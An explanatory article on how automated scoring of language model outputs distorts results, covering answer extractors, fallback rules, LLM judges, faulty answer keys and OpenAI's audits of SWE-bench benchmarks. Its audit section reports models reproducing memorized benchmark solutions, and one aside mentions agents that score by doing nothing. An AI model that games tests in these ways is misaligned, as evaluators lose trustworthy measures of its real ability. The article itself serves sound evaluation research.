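# Ceilings, Floors and Biases in Automated Scoring of Language Model Outputs

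## Automated scoring tools and how they distort what they measure

Automated scoring uses software to grade the outputs of language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. An evaluator gives a model a set of questions or tasks, called a benchmark, and runs code that turns each response into a number. Averages of these numbers appear in the comparison tables that accompany new models and support many research claims that a model reasons well, flatters its users or refuses harmful requests. The grading software may be a few lines of code that compare two strings, or it may be another language model with a page of instructions.

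People can score model outputs, but doing so is slow and expensive. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) trace the difficulty of automating the task to what they call the Key Problem. A model can word the same correct answer in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognizing that two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models. Evaluators therefore either restrict answers to forms that simple code can check or use a model to grade them.

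"Instrument" means everything in this process that shapes the score: the prompt, settings, grading code, scale and averaging. An artifact is a pattern in the scores caused by the instrument rather than the models.

### One answer on its way to a score

A test question might ask what 35 pens cost at €1.20 each, with a prompt telling the model to show its reasoning and finish with a line that starts with "ANSWER:". The settings fix how randomly the model picks its words (the temperature), how much reasoning it may do and how long its output may be. The prompt and settings can both change the score before grading starts. For instance, a tight length limit can cut a model off before it reaches its last line. Biderman and colleagues note that the prompt style that works best differs from model to model, so using the same prompt for all of them can favour some over others. *Automated Evaluation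 of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the government AI institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore recommends grading every model the same way, but notes that prompts may have to vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best.

An answer extractor, or parser, searches a model's free text for a marker and returns what follows it. If a model writes that thirty-five pens come to €42.00 and adds the line "ANSWER: €42.00", the extractor returns "€42.00". If the model ends with "so you'll pay €42" instead, the extractor finds nothing, and the software applies a fallback rule to determine what to record. These rules affect the final average. Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts a missing answer line as a wrong answer but leaves an answer out of the calculation if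 the grading model's verdict is unreadable. AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four answers: one correct, one incorrect, one on which the scoring code crashes and one with an unreadable verdict. If the run continues past the crash, Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, because only the correct and incorrect answers remain in the denominator.

Next the scoring rule compares "€42.00" with the answer key, the stored list of answers that count as correct. The key contains "42". If the rule compares the two as text, they differ and the model gets 0. If it removes the currency sign and compares them as numbers, they match and the model gets 1. Those are the only possible scores here, but an essay might be scored from 1 to 10.

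The last step in scoring is to average the results. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes these results as a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per test item. A row can be reduced to a single score in more than one way. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, is meant to be scored by averaging over all questions. According to Biderman and colleagues, averaging the 57 subject scores instead changes the result by several percentage points. Repeated attempts add another choice. Suppose a model gets three independent tries at each task in a set and has a 75% chance of success on each try. The same model scores 75% if every try counts equally, about 98% if one success is enough, and about 42% if all three must succeed.

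### Four kinds of scorer

String matching suits short, definite answers. For the question "What is the capital of France?", code checks whether the output contains "Paris". AISI's *Standard Scorers* lists one function that accepts the word anywhere in the output and another that by default expects it at the end. The first accepts the correct reply "Paris, on the Seine", which the second rejects, but it also accepts the wrong reply "Not Paris but Lyon".

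Unit tests grade code by running it. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list. One test checks that the function returns 2 for the list 3, 1, 2, and another checks that it returns 2.5 for 1, 2, 3, 4. A function that passes both tests is graded as correct even if it crashes on an empty list, because no test covers that case. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports in Python projects, uses the same method on a larger scale. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a fix passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the ones that already passed.

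A trained classifier is a model, often a small one, that has learned to recognize a category from examples labeled by people. An evaluator who wants to know how often a chatbot refuses requests might use a classifier that gives each reply a score between 0 and 1, and count every score above 0.5 as a refusal. If the chatbot declines to name a drug dose but explains at length what a pharmacist would check, the classifier might return 0.55. This partly helpful reply would then count as a refusal, although it would not with a cutoff of 0.6.

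An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare outputs. The grading criterion can be one sentence, such as this one from AISI's documentation: "The answer should name Paris as the capital of France." A competent judge would accept "Paris, on the Seine" and reject a reply that gives Lyon as the capital. In pointwise scoring, the judge rates one output at a time on a numerical scale. In pairwise comparison, it reports which of two outputs is better.

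Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever possible, because it is fast, cheap and reproducible, and with a model where the task demands flexibility. Code tends to reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. LLM judges can grade free text, but their scores vary between runs and need checking against human ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation favors measuring properties that a machine can score easily over the property of real interest. For example, it is much easier to count correct final answers than to grade the reasoning that led to them.

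### Noise, bias, reliability and validity

Noise is error that varies between measurements with no consistent direction. Some of it comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently on each run. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove this noise, partly because the provider's servers process requests in varying batches. Bias is systematic error, so averaging over repeated runs does not remove it. For example, an extractor that misses answers in bold type will miss them on every run.

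Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result, whether or not the result is right. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property its users take it to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies measurement theory from the social sciences to LLM judges. It links random error to lower reliability and systematic error to lower validity. It also separates the broad idea behind a test from the definition researchers adopt, the scoring procedure and the resulting scores. For example, "helpfulness" might be defined as "answers the user's question completely" and rated by a judge from 1 to 10, giving a score of 8.3. Validity problems can arise at each step.

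*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that high reliability is necessary for high validity but not sufficient. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer in its prompt is perfectly reliable, since it returns the same verdicts whenever it gets the same pairs in the same order, but those verdicts contain no information about quality. Truong and Koyejo give a more extreme example, a benchmark made of 1,000 copies of one easy question, which is internally very consistent but nearly worthless. In practice, anyone can check reliability by running the instrument again, but checking validity requires outside evidence of what the right score would have been.

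### Three ceilings that look alike

A ceiling is the highest score an instrument can give, or the level above which it can no longer separate better from worse. A floor is the score it gives when the property being measured is absent, or the level below which it cannot detect differences. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing earns about 25%, so a score of 27% is almost no evidence of ability.

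Suppose a table lists three strong models at 95, 95 and 94 out of 100. At least three different mechanisms could produce those scores.

The questions may be too easy, in which case all three models answer nearly everything correctly, their few misses are real mistakes, and the remedy is harder questions. In the simplest form of item response theory, a branch of test statistics, a question that a model gets right with probability *P* adds *P*(1 − *P*) to the precision of the measurement. This is 0.25 at *P* = 0.5 but only about 0.02 at *P* = 0.98, so roughly thirteen of these easy questions carry as much information as one that the model gets right half the time. Truong and Koyejo conclude that a benchmark can have a respectable overall reliability of 0.92 and still fall below 0.80 for the best models, which are usually the ones people want to rank.

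Alternatively, the scores may have reached the top of the scale. Suppose a judge rates essays from 1 to 10 and gives almost every competent essay a 9 or a 10, and the evaluator multiplies the average by ten for the table. The essays still differ, and the same judge might well distinguish them side by side, but it can't score any of them above 10. A finer scale or pairwise comparison might help, but new essay topics would not necessarily.

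The remaining possibility is a faulty answer key. If five of the 100 stored answers are wrong, a flawless model scores 95, and a model can reach 100 only by reproducing the errors. The response matrix helps detect these errors, because strong models will tend to fail the same five items and often give the same "wrong" answer to each. A reader who sees only the average will mistake the missing five points for room to improve.

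Saturation occurs when scores crowd so close to a ceiling that models can no longer be ranked. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) uses a strict definition, which requires that the top models be statistically indistinguishable and that their scores be close to the highest level observed on the benchmark. A tie among the top models at 40% counts as stagnation instead. Human-level scores don't amount to saturation either, because models at or above that level may still differ measurably. Anthropic defines saturation as an agent passing all the solvable tasks, which allows for a ceiling below 100%. Neither definition identifies what causes the ceiling, and the repair depends on the cause.

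### A simple measurement model

For a given instrument, the score of model *m* is roughly

$$X_m = \text{clip}\,(q_m + a + b_m + e_m)$$

where *q* is the model's true quality, *a* is an offset that the instrument adds to every model alike, *b* is an offset specific to this model on this instrument, and *e* is noise. "Clip" means that any value beyond the end of the scale becomes the end of the scale. Away from the ends, the gap between models A and B is

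$$X_A - X_B = (q_A - q_B) + (b_A - b_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

The shared offset *a* cancels when the same grader scores every model, so a strict grader who takes five points off each one doesn't change the ranking. The offset still distorts claims about absolute performance ("the model answers 80% of questions correctly") and comparisons between scores from different instruments. It can also shrink differences near a ceiling. If two models deserve 8.5 and 9.5 out of 10 and a lenient judge adds a point to both, they score 9.5 and 10, which halves the gap between them.

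Noise in a score shrinks as the test grows, though it does not cancel out completely. For a model that gets 80% of right-or-wrong questions correct, the standard error of its score is about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 0.6 with 4,000.

The model-specific offset *b* is the dangerous term because it neither cancels nor shrinks. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses a fuller version of the equation for LLM judges, with separate terms for systems, test items, judges and all their combinations. There, *b* corresponds to the term for a particular system paired with a particular judge. Only adding judges reduces this term, however many test items are used. Such offsets can arise at any point in the chain, from a model's formatting habits to a judge's bias toward a certain style. A prompt may even measure different properties in different models, such as uncertainty in one and refusal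 policy in another (*Machine Psychometrics*, 2026).

In an invented example, models A and B each answer 80 of 100 arithmetic questions correctly. The key contains two errors, both on questions that the two models get right. Model A always writes the "ANSWER:" line. In ten of its outputs, eight of them correct, model B states the result in a sentence instead, and the fallback rule counts all ten as wrong. The evaluator then replaces the extractor with an LLM judge that uses the same faulty key. The judge finds every answer, but it also accepts five of model B's wrong ones because the working looks thorough. The table does not include noise.

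| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 80 | 80 |
| Right answers that the key rejects (shared offset) | −2 | −2 |
| Right answers that the extractor misses (model-specific offset) | 0 | −8 |
| **Score with the extractor** | **78** | **70** |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts (model-specific offset) | 0 | +5 |
| **Score with the judge** | **78** | **83** |

Model A appears eight points better than model B at arithmetic when the extractor scores the answers, and five points worse when the judge does. Adding ten thousand more questions of the same kind would only narrow the error bars around the wrong gap. Model B could be seven points better than model A and still score lower under the extractor if it kept its formatting habit.

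The scores alone cannot reveal the offsets. Model B's 70 could come from a quality of 80 with offsets of −10 or a quality of 70 with none. The usual reliability statistics do not help and may mislead. Classical test theory defines reliability as the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores, but its "true score" is the average over endless repetitions with the same instrument, so it already includes *b*. Offsets unrelated to quality spread the models further apart and raise the reliability figure. Separating *b* from *q* requires a human grader or a second instrument that errs in different ways from the first, because two judges that both reward long answers will agree about model B.

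## Extracting an answer from a model's text

In the invented example, model B lost eight points because it gave correct answers in sentences and the extractor missed them. Real extractors can lower a model's score by much more. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the open model Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 grade-school math problems in the GSM8K test set and scored the same saved outputs with three extractors. The scores were 90.4%, 87.9% and 54.6%.

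### From text to verdict

Most extractors use regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns in text. For example, `ANSWER:\s*(.+)` matches "ANSWER:" and any spaces that follow, then captures the rest of the line. The search may cover the whole response, the part after a marker, or only the last line. In one cybersecurity task that *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examines, the extractor reads only the last line, so a model gets no credit for attack techniques that it identifies in its reasoning but leaves out of that line.

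A pattern can match several times, so the code must pick one match. Suppose a model writes "Answer: (B) looks right at first" and, three paragraphs later, "Answer: (C)". Code that keeps the first match records B, even though the model settled on C. The last match is usually better when a model reasons before it commits to an answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used the last valid marker for this reason. This raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 76.7% to 93.0%, but made little difference to the other five models, which tended to answer more directly. The last match can also be wrong. If a model ends with "The total is 42. I checked it in 2 ways", an extractor that takes the last number records 2.

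The extractor then normalizes what it found by removing differences that shouldn't affect the grade, such as capital letters, trailing zeros, commas in large numbers and the currency sign in the pen example. Too much normalization changes the answer. For example, deleting every comma turns "3,5", the German way to write three and a half, into 35.

Verma's extractors differed mainly in how they chose among candidates. One took the last number in the response and found 1,192 correct answers. A stricter one accepted only a number after the marker `####` and found 1,159, because the final value was elsewhere in some responses. The loosest looked for phrases such as "final answer" or a closing equation, and took the last number only if it found neither. It found only 720 correct answers, because its patterns also matched intermediate arithmetic. These errors are harder to notice than misses because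 they don't appear in a log of failed extractions, and a number from the middle of a calculation looks like any other wrong answer.

### When the extractor finds nothing

MMAD, an image benchmark for industrial inspection, includes questions about whether a part is defective, with the options "Yes" and "No". One model replied, "The object is a nail." *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) uses this reply to show how much can depend on the fallback rule. A human reader would say the model gave no answer. The key contained "Yes", and the common rules would grade the reply as follows.

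| Fallback rule | Benchmarks that use it | Grade for "The object is a nail" |
|---|---|---|
| Closest option: choose the option spelled most like the reply | MMAD, OmniMedVQA, PMC-VQA | Correct |
| Random option | MMMU, ScienceQA | Correct half the time |
| Default class: record a fixed label, here "yes" | POPE | Correct |
| Abstention: record no answer | MathVision | Wrong |

The closest-option rule compares letters and ignores meaning. MMAD's code calls a standard Python function that measures how many characters two strings share in the same order. The reply contains an "e" and, later, an "s", which match two letters of "Yes", but it matches only the "o" of "No". On the function's scale from 0 to 1, the similarity is about 0.17 for "Yes" and 0.09 for "No". Both are far below the function's default cutoff of 0.6, but MMAD's code sets the cutoff to zero, so it always selects an option.

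Evaluators can also drop unreadable replies from the average, and this choice can change the sign of a result. Gringras compared Gemini 3 Pro on its own with the same model inside ReAct, a program that lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. ReAct made the model 1.6 percentage points less safe when unreadable replies were counted as unsafe, but 0.6 points safer when they were left out.

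### Scoring without reading the text

Likelihood scoring needs no extractor, because the model doesn't write anything. The evaluator gives the model the question and the options, then looks up the probability it assigns to each option letter as the next token (a word or part of a word). The most probable letter counts as the answer. In the nail example, this method would return A or B, even though the model answered neither when it wrote freely.

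Likelihood scoring works only if the model puts the answer letter at the position where the evaluator looks for it. Verma tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The model scored 77.2% when it wrote its answers and 75.8% with a conventional form of likelihood scoring. The score fell to 21.1%, slightly below random guessing, when Verma put the questions into a chat format and read the probabilities at the first position of the reply, where this model did not reliably place the letter. In a similar comparison, the gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so no single correction would fix all three models' scores.

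Some models also favor a letter regardless of the question. On the medical benchmark OmniMedVQA, Hasan and Lwowski found that Llama-3.2-11B gave "A" the highest probability on 459 of 600 items, although "A" was correct on 29% of them. The model's accuracy was 40.3% under likelihood scoring and 56.5% under the closest-option rule.

### Eight benchmarks with the outputs held fixed

Hasan and Lwowski tested how much of a published score comes from the grading code alone. They took the official scoring code of eight peer-reviewed benchmarks for models that read images, and ran five open models small enough for a single 16 GB graphics card. They generated each response once, at temperature zero, then changed the fallback rule and rescored the stored responses, so any change in the score had to come from the rule.

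The effect was largest on MMAD's 1,670 items:

| Model | No readable letter | Closest option | Abstention | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 29% | 0.656 | 0.444 | 0.212 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37% | 0.741 | 0.522 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | same score under both | same score under both | 0 |

The prompt did not cause the problem, since it already included an instruction to answer directly with the option's letter. Pixtral once replied, "Here's the option's letter from the choices directly." Hasan and Lwowski raised the output limit from 16 tokens to 64, but the gap was still 18 points for Pixtral and 17 for Llama.

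To find out which rule was more accurate, the researchers had people read 130 of the MMAD responses from these two models. The code had found no letter in 110 of them, and the other 20 were clean replies included for comparison. The readers saw the question, the options and the response, but not the answer key or the result of any rule. They recorded which option the model had chosen, or that it had chosen none or contradicted itself. Two people agreed on 38 of the 40 responses that both labeled. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same instructions, matched the human label on 127 of 130, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.956. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and its maximum is 1.

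The models committed to an option in only 23% of the 110 replies without a readable letter, but the closest-option rule marked 72% of the 110 correct. Abstention instead scored the models too low, because it gave no credit for the 17% of replies in which they stated the correct answer in words, such as "No."

These figures can be put into the measurement model from the previous section. If the extractor reads all other replies correctly, the fallback gives model *m* an offset of

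$$b_m = f_m\,(c_m - t_m)$$

where *f* is the share of replies on which the fallback fires, *c* is the share of those that it marks correct, and *t* is the share that really contain the correct answer. Abstention sets *c* to zero. A random choice among *k* options makes it about 1/*k*. With the human readers' figures, *c* is 0.72 for the closest-option rule and *t* is 0.17. A model that fails to give a letter 30% of the time would therefore gain about 16 points under the closest-option rule and lose about 5 under abstention.

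The formula also explains why the largest gaps appeared on a yes/no test. The closest-option rule tended to pick "Yes", which was often right, whereas a random choice among four options is right only a quarter of the time. Gemma's replies on MMMU, a college-level exam, triggered the fallback about as often as Pixtral's on MMAD (27% against 29%), but the gap on MMMU was only 4 to 7 points.

The closest-option rule can also lower scores. The official code for PMC-VQA, a set of medical image questions, applies it to every reply, even when the parser has already read a clear letter. For Llama-3.2-11B, the rule replaced a correct answer with a different option on 153 of 600 items. The model's score fell by a net 19 points, whereas it rose by 22 on MMAD.

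ScienceQA's code looks for "The answer is X." with a bare letter, but the models usually wrote "The answer is (X)." with parentheses. Accepting both forms, and abstaining on outputs that were still unreadable, raised Llama's score from 44.8% to 74.3%.

Changing only the fallback did not reliably reorder the models, and the strongest model still ranked first. The results are therefore less worrying for leaderboards than for anyone who uses the score itself. A factory choosing an inspection model needs to know whether Pixtral is right 44% or 66% of the time, and the human readings indicate that neither number is correct.

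### Format errors that look like findings

Extraction errors do the most damage when they vary with whatever the researcher is studying. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested whether a wrong answer earlier in a conversation leads a model to make mistakes even when it has the right evidence. In a synthetic test with a small model, the scorer accepted 154 of 400 responses when the conversation contained no earlier wrong answer, and none of 400 when it did. This 38.5-point difference looked like the effect the researchers were looking for.

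Then they read the responses. Every answer that the scorer had rejected was correct, but the model had added a source tag after the answer, as the prompt requested, and the parser had treated the tag as part of the answer. When they deleted the tags, the same parser accepted all 800 responses. The earlier wrong answer had made the model more likely to add the tag but had never led it to answer incorrectly. If the model had used the tag equally often in both conditions, the scores would have been too low, but the difference between them would have been about right.

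The same study contains smaller errors of this type. In one run, an AI review found that six of 12 answers scored as wrong gave the right number with a unit or description, such as "115 students", but the answer key had only the number. In another, the scorer rejected 23 answer lines because the model had put them in bold.

Gringras found two bugs while comparing agent frameworks, software packages that wrap a model in extra prompts and tools. The first was in a fallback pattern that accepted any capital letter standing alone. When a reply began "I can determine that...", the code recorded "I" as the chosen option. Replies from the CrewAI framework averaged one character, while those from the OpenAI Agents SDK were about 765 characters long. The two frameworks' scores on a test of factual recall differed by 48 points. Restricting the pattern to the letters A to E cut the difference to 15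 points, which Gringras also attributes to formatting.

The second bug was in the prompt. BBQ measures bias partly by checking whether a model says "unknown" when a story doesn't contain enough information. Its answer options sit in a separate data field, and the code for the framework tests never copied them into the prompt. The models therefore could not choose "unknown". All four had a 0% rate of choosing it in all three frameworks, so the frameworks appeared to have made them far more biased. Gringras discovered both bugs by reading the raw prompts and replies. A specification curve, which repeats an analysis under many combinations of reasonable choices, had not revealed the stray-letter error.

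In Epstein's *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark of 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, exact matching made models look worse at reasoning. Each model answers every question twice, once unaided and once with the text of the relevant rule. A model that is wrong only the first time has failed to recall the rule, and one that is wrong both times is counted as failing to reason from it. But exact matching also rejects a correct answer both times if its wording or punctuation differs from the key's. An early version counted 168 reasoning failures among 3,042 pairs of answers. Epstein inspected the questions behind most of them and found that many of the answers were right. One model had written "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb", and others had used a different kind of dash in "2-6".

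Epstein gave nine of the free-text questions a fixed list of options and ran every model on them again. Reasoning failures on those nine fell from 107 to 16, and the total fell to 77. Some of that drop may reflect better answers rather than better scoring, since recognizing an answer in a list is easier than producing it, and the data can't separate the two. Normalizing the text to ignore case, underscores, dashes and leading articles recovers only 25 of the 107, because most of the others were paraphrases.

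### Which models lose points

Extraction errors affect some models more than others, so they don't cancel in comparisons. An extractor works best on models that write answers the way its author expected. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, regular expressions failed to find an answer in 25.2% of replies from Llama-3 8B and 1.1% of those from Falcon-3 7B. Size alone doesn't explain such differences, but it can matter within a family. On an easier science test, the regular expressions failed on 97.6% of replies from the smallest EuroLLM model and on none from the 9-billion-parameter version. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) found invalid answers in 6.5% to 14% of cases for a Llama model on two fact-checking datasets, and in at most 0.1% for a Qwen model.

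Strict answer matching can lower scores especially sharply for models with specialized training. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* reports that Primus-Merged, a model adapted for cybersecurity, scored 0.3% when its output had to match the answer key exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning of the output had to match. Someone who saw only the first score might conclude that the specialized training had destroyed the ability it was meant to improve.

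Long answers can also lose points when the extractor fails to find the answer, which can make a model seem more capable when it is brief. In *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed prompts and replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the science and math parts of MMLU rose from 80.4% to 92.7% when it had to answer more tersely. But the extractor had found no answer in more than 5% of its full-length replies, so at least some of the gain probably came from easier parsing. GPT-5.4, whose full-length replies did not have this problem, went from 93.0% to 93.2%.

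The mechanism also disadvantages models that answer in languages other than English. A Spanish reply may end with "Respuesta: B" when the pattern expects "Answer: B". A German reply may write twelve hundred as "1.200", which most English-language code reads as 1.2. A benchmark that translates its questions but keeps its original extractor will tend to underestimate models trained to reply in the user's language. Scorer errors also affected a Greek fine-tuning study that a later section covers.

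The direction of the error also depends on the fallback. If replies that can't be parsed are treated as abstentions, a verbose model can only lose points on them, but if the fallback guesses an answer, the model can gain points, as Pixtral did on MMAD.

### Whether better models make the problem disappear

Extraction errors may become less common as models improve, because stronger models generally follow instructions more closely. Three of the five models in Hasan and Lwowski's MMAD test always gave a clean letter, so the choice of fallback made no difference to them. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), the scoring code obtained a valid answer from 99.9% of about 102,000 responses. However, that code used a language model to read the answers, with regular expressions as a backup, and the 99.9% includes any answers it extracted incorrectly.

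Answers in harder formats are still difficult to extract. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. Many of these problems require a list of answers, which the scorer compares with the key by position, so one missing line can cause every later answer to be marked wrong. After light clean-up code removed item labels and repaired lists in the wrong format, Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 61.0 to 75.1 out of 100 and Gemini 3.6 Flash from 49.6 to 56.4. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 52.2 and so fell behind Gemini 3.6 Flash.

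A parser can misgrade a model even when the model always answers with a letter. Hasan and Lwowski also ran MMAD on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before answering. It always gave a letter, so the fallback was never used. But its reasoning often repeated the list of options, and the parser searched the whole text. Of MMAD's thirteen scoring scripts, eleven keep the last matching letter, which agreed with the model's stated answer in every case where it had finished. These scripts gave the model 78.4%. The other two keep the first matching letter and gave the same outputs 68.9%, which is 9.5 points lower.

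The best models now rarely trigger fallback rules on simple multiple-choice questions, so the objection holds there, but not for extraction in general, where longer reasoning gives the parser more chances to make mistakes. Some hospitals and factories also still use smaller models because their data must stay on site, and these models often give rambling answers.

### Repairs

The simplest improvement is to check the requested answer line first. *PetriBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, requires a line that starts with "Final Answer:", and its parser looks there first. If the marker is missing, the parser takes the last standalone number or true/false value. If it finds neither, the answer counts as wrong. For models that reason at length, a parser should skip the reasoning. It should also accept harmless variants, such as bold type and letters in parentheses, and reject letters that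 aren't among the options.

A language model can extract answers from wording that fixed patterns miss. MathVista, another of the eight benchmarks, uses one before it applies the closest-option rule. In Hasan and Lwowski's tests, this step reduced the effect of that fallback from 10 points to 0.9. The extractor also needs testing. *LogicSkills* (2026), a logic benchmark, checked its extractor on 100 responses using a second model and a human reviewer, and estimated that it was faithful in 98% to 99% of cases. The extractor should not have access to the answer key, because it could then pick whichever part of a rambling reply matches the key.

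Hasan and Lwowski recommend that benchmarks publish the non-compliance rate, the share of replies that trigger the fallback. The rate is easy to publish, and it is the most that a score could change under a different fallback rule. If two models differ by five points and each triggered the fallback on 1% of its replies, the fallback can't explain the difference. The rate doesn't count replies where the parser read a letter from the wrong place, so benchmarks should also state where the parser looks and which match it keeps.

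It helps to separate replies that the code couldn't read from replies that never finished. At a limit of 256 tokens, Verma found that 59.2% of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K responses were cut off and that its accuracy was 51.6%. At 1,024 tokens, the figures were 0.2% and 93.2%. A better extractor would have recovered few of the answers missing at 256 tokens, because the model had not yet written them. Epstein lists unparseable replies separately and reports that counting them as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0%.

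Hasan and Lwowski also advise publishing scores under at least two rules. For Pixtral on MMAD, a report would then give 44% under abstention and 66% under the closest-option rule, showing readers how much the score depends on the rule. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* similarly adds results from a second parser that accepts any unambiguous variant without using the answer key. The true score may still lie outside the range of the reported scores. On PMC-VQA, the closest-option rule gave Llama a lower score than abstention because it also overwrote answers that the parser had read correctly.

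When the two scores are far apart, someone has to read the replies. In Hasan and Lwowski's procedure, people label a sample of replies without seeing the answer key, and once a language model matches their labels closely enough, it can label the rest. Hasan and Lwowski estimate that this takes about one person-day per benchmark.

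## Wrong answer keys, faulty tests and exhausted benchmarks

A score can be wrong even when the extractor reads every answer correctly, because answer keys and unit tests also contain mistakes. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* sorts flawed benchmark questions into ambiguous questions, incorrect keys and grading faults. The previous section covered grading faults. Incorrect keys and badly specified tasks are harder to find, because someone has to know the right answer.

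### How faulty items move a score

Suppose a share *ε* of a benchmark's items reject correct work, because the key is wrong or the tests demand something the task never mentioned. Another share *λ* accept anything, because their tests check too little. A model that can solve a fraction *p* of the tasks then scores roughly

$$S = \lambda + (1 - \varepsilon - \lambda)\,p$$

A flawless model scores 1 − *ε*, and a model that can do nothing scores *λ*. With *ε* at 5% and *λ* at 10%, a weak model that deserves 30% gets 35.5%, while a strong one that deserves 90% gets 86.5%. The true gap of 60 points shrinks to 51. (A later section describes agents that score by doing nothing at all.)

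A few wrong keys matter much more for strong models than for weak ones, because strong models make few real mistakes. The table assumes that 5% of items reject every correct answer and that no items accept wrong answers.

| Tasks the model can solve | Score | Share of its failures that faulty items cause |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

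Wrong answer keys mostly shift all models' scores by a similar amount, so they usually don't change the ranking unless some models reproduce the errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, and notes that a model whose answer matches a wrong key may have memorized it. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cites earlier work in which label errors could lead users to pick the weaker model.

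Efforts to make a test hard can also raise its error rate. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions across many disciplines, was built from questions that leading models failed, and a question with a wrong key passes that filter almost every time. If 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and models solve 80% of the sound ones, the filter keeps 19 sound questions and about 5 faulty ones out of every 100, an error rate of about 21%. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* disputes roughly 30% of the answers in those two subjects and blames the incentive used to build the benchmark. It adds that reviewers did not have to verify a question's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes.

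### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The same selection effect influences what an audit can find. SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python bug reports, had already been screened in 2024, when three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the dataset.

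OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any they flagged. The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests enforced an implementation detail that the description left out. In one task, the model must write a tool to read Python's type hints, and the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails with an import error. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three, so a model can fix the described bug and still fail. The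 other seven had assorted faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that gave o3, a strong model, trouble. For the whole benchmark, the audit supports a minimum of 82 out of 500 problems, or 16.4%. The audit could find tests that are too strict but was poorly suited to finding tests that are too weak, because o3 would have passed those consistently and they would have been left out of the sample.

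If all 82 problems had been impossible, a flawless model would have scored 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter named `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

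OpenAI then checked for memorization more broadly. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task, trying to draw out details the models had not been given. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the text of one fix given only the task's identifier. A model with such knowledge can meet a hidden requirement that a better programmer would miss, so the faulty tests had begun to reward exposure to the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

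### SWE-Bench Pro and the passes that should not exist

That recommendation lasted five months. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first, software agents ran the tests and inspected the code before a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks were labeled broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and labeled 249 broken. OpenAI estimates overall that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

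The faults fell into four types:

- tests that enforce details the prompt does not specify
- prompts that omit requirements which the tests check and nobody could reasonably infer
- tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work passes
- prompts that point toward the wrong behavior

The filter covered all 731 tasks, so these counts are a better guide to the whole benchmark than the earlier 59.4%. They still leave out any faults the filter missed, since the other 445 tasks got no close review. Reviewing a random sample of those tasks would have given an estimate of how many were faulty. The counts could also be too high, because reviewers who see only suspicious tasks may come to expect faults. OpenAI tried to limit this by having the engineers form a judgment before they used the filter's analysis.

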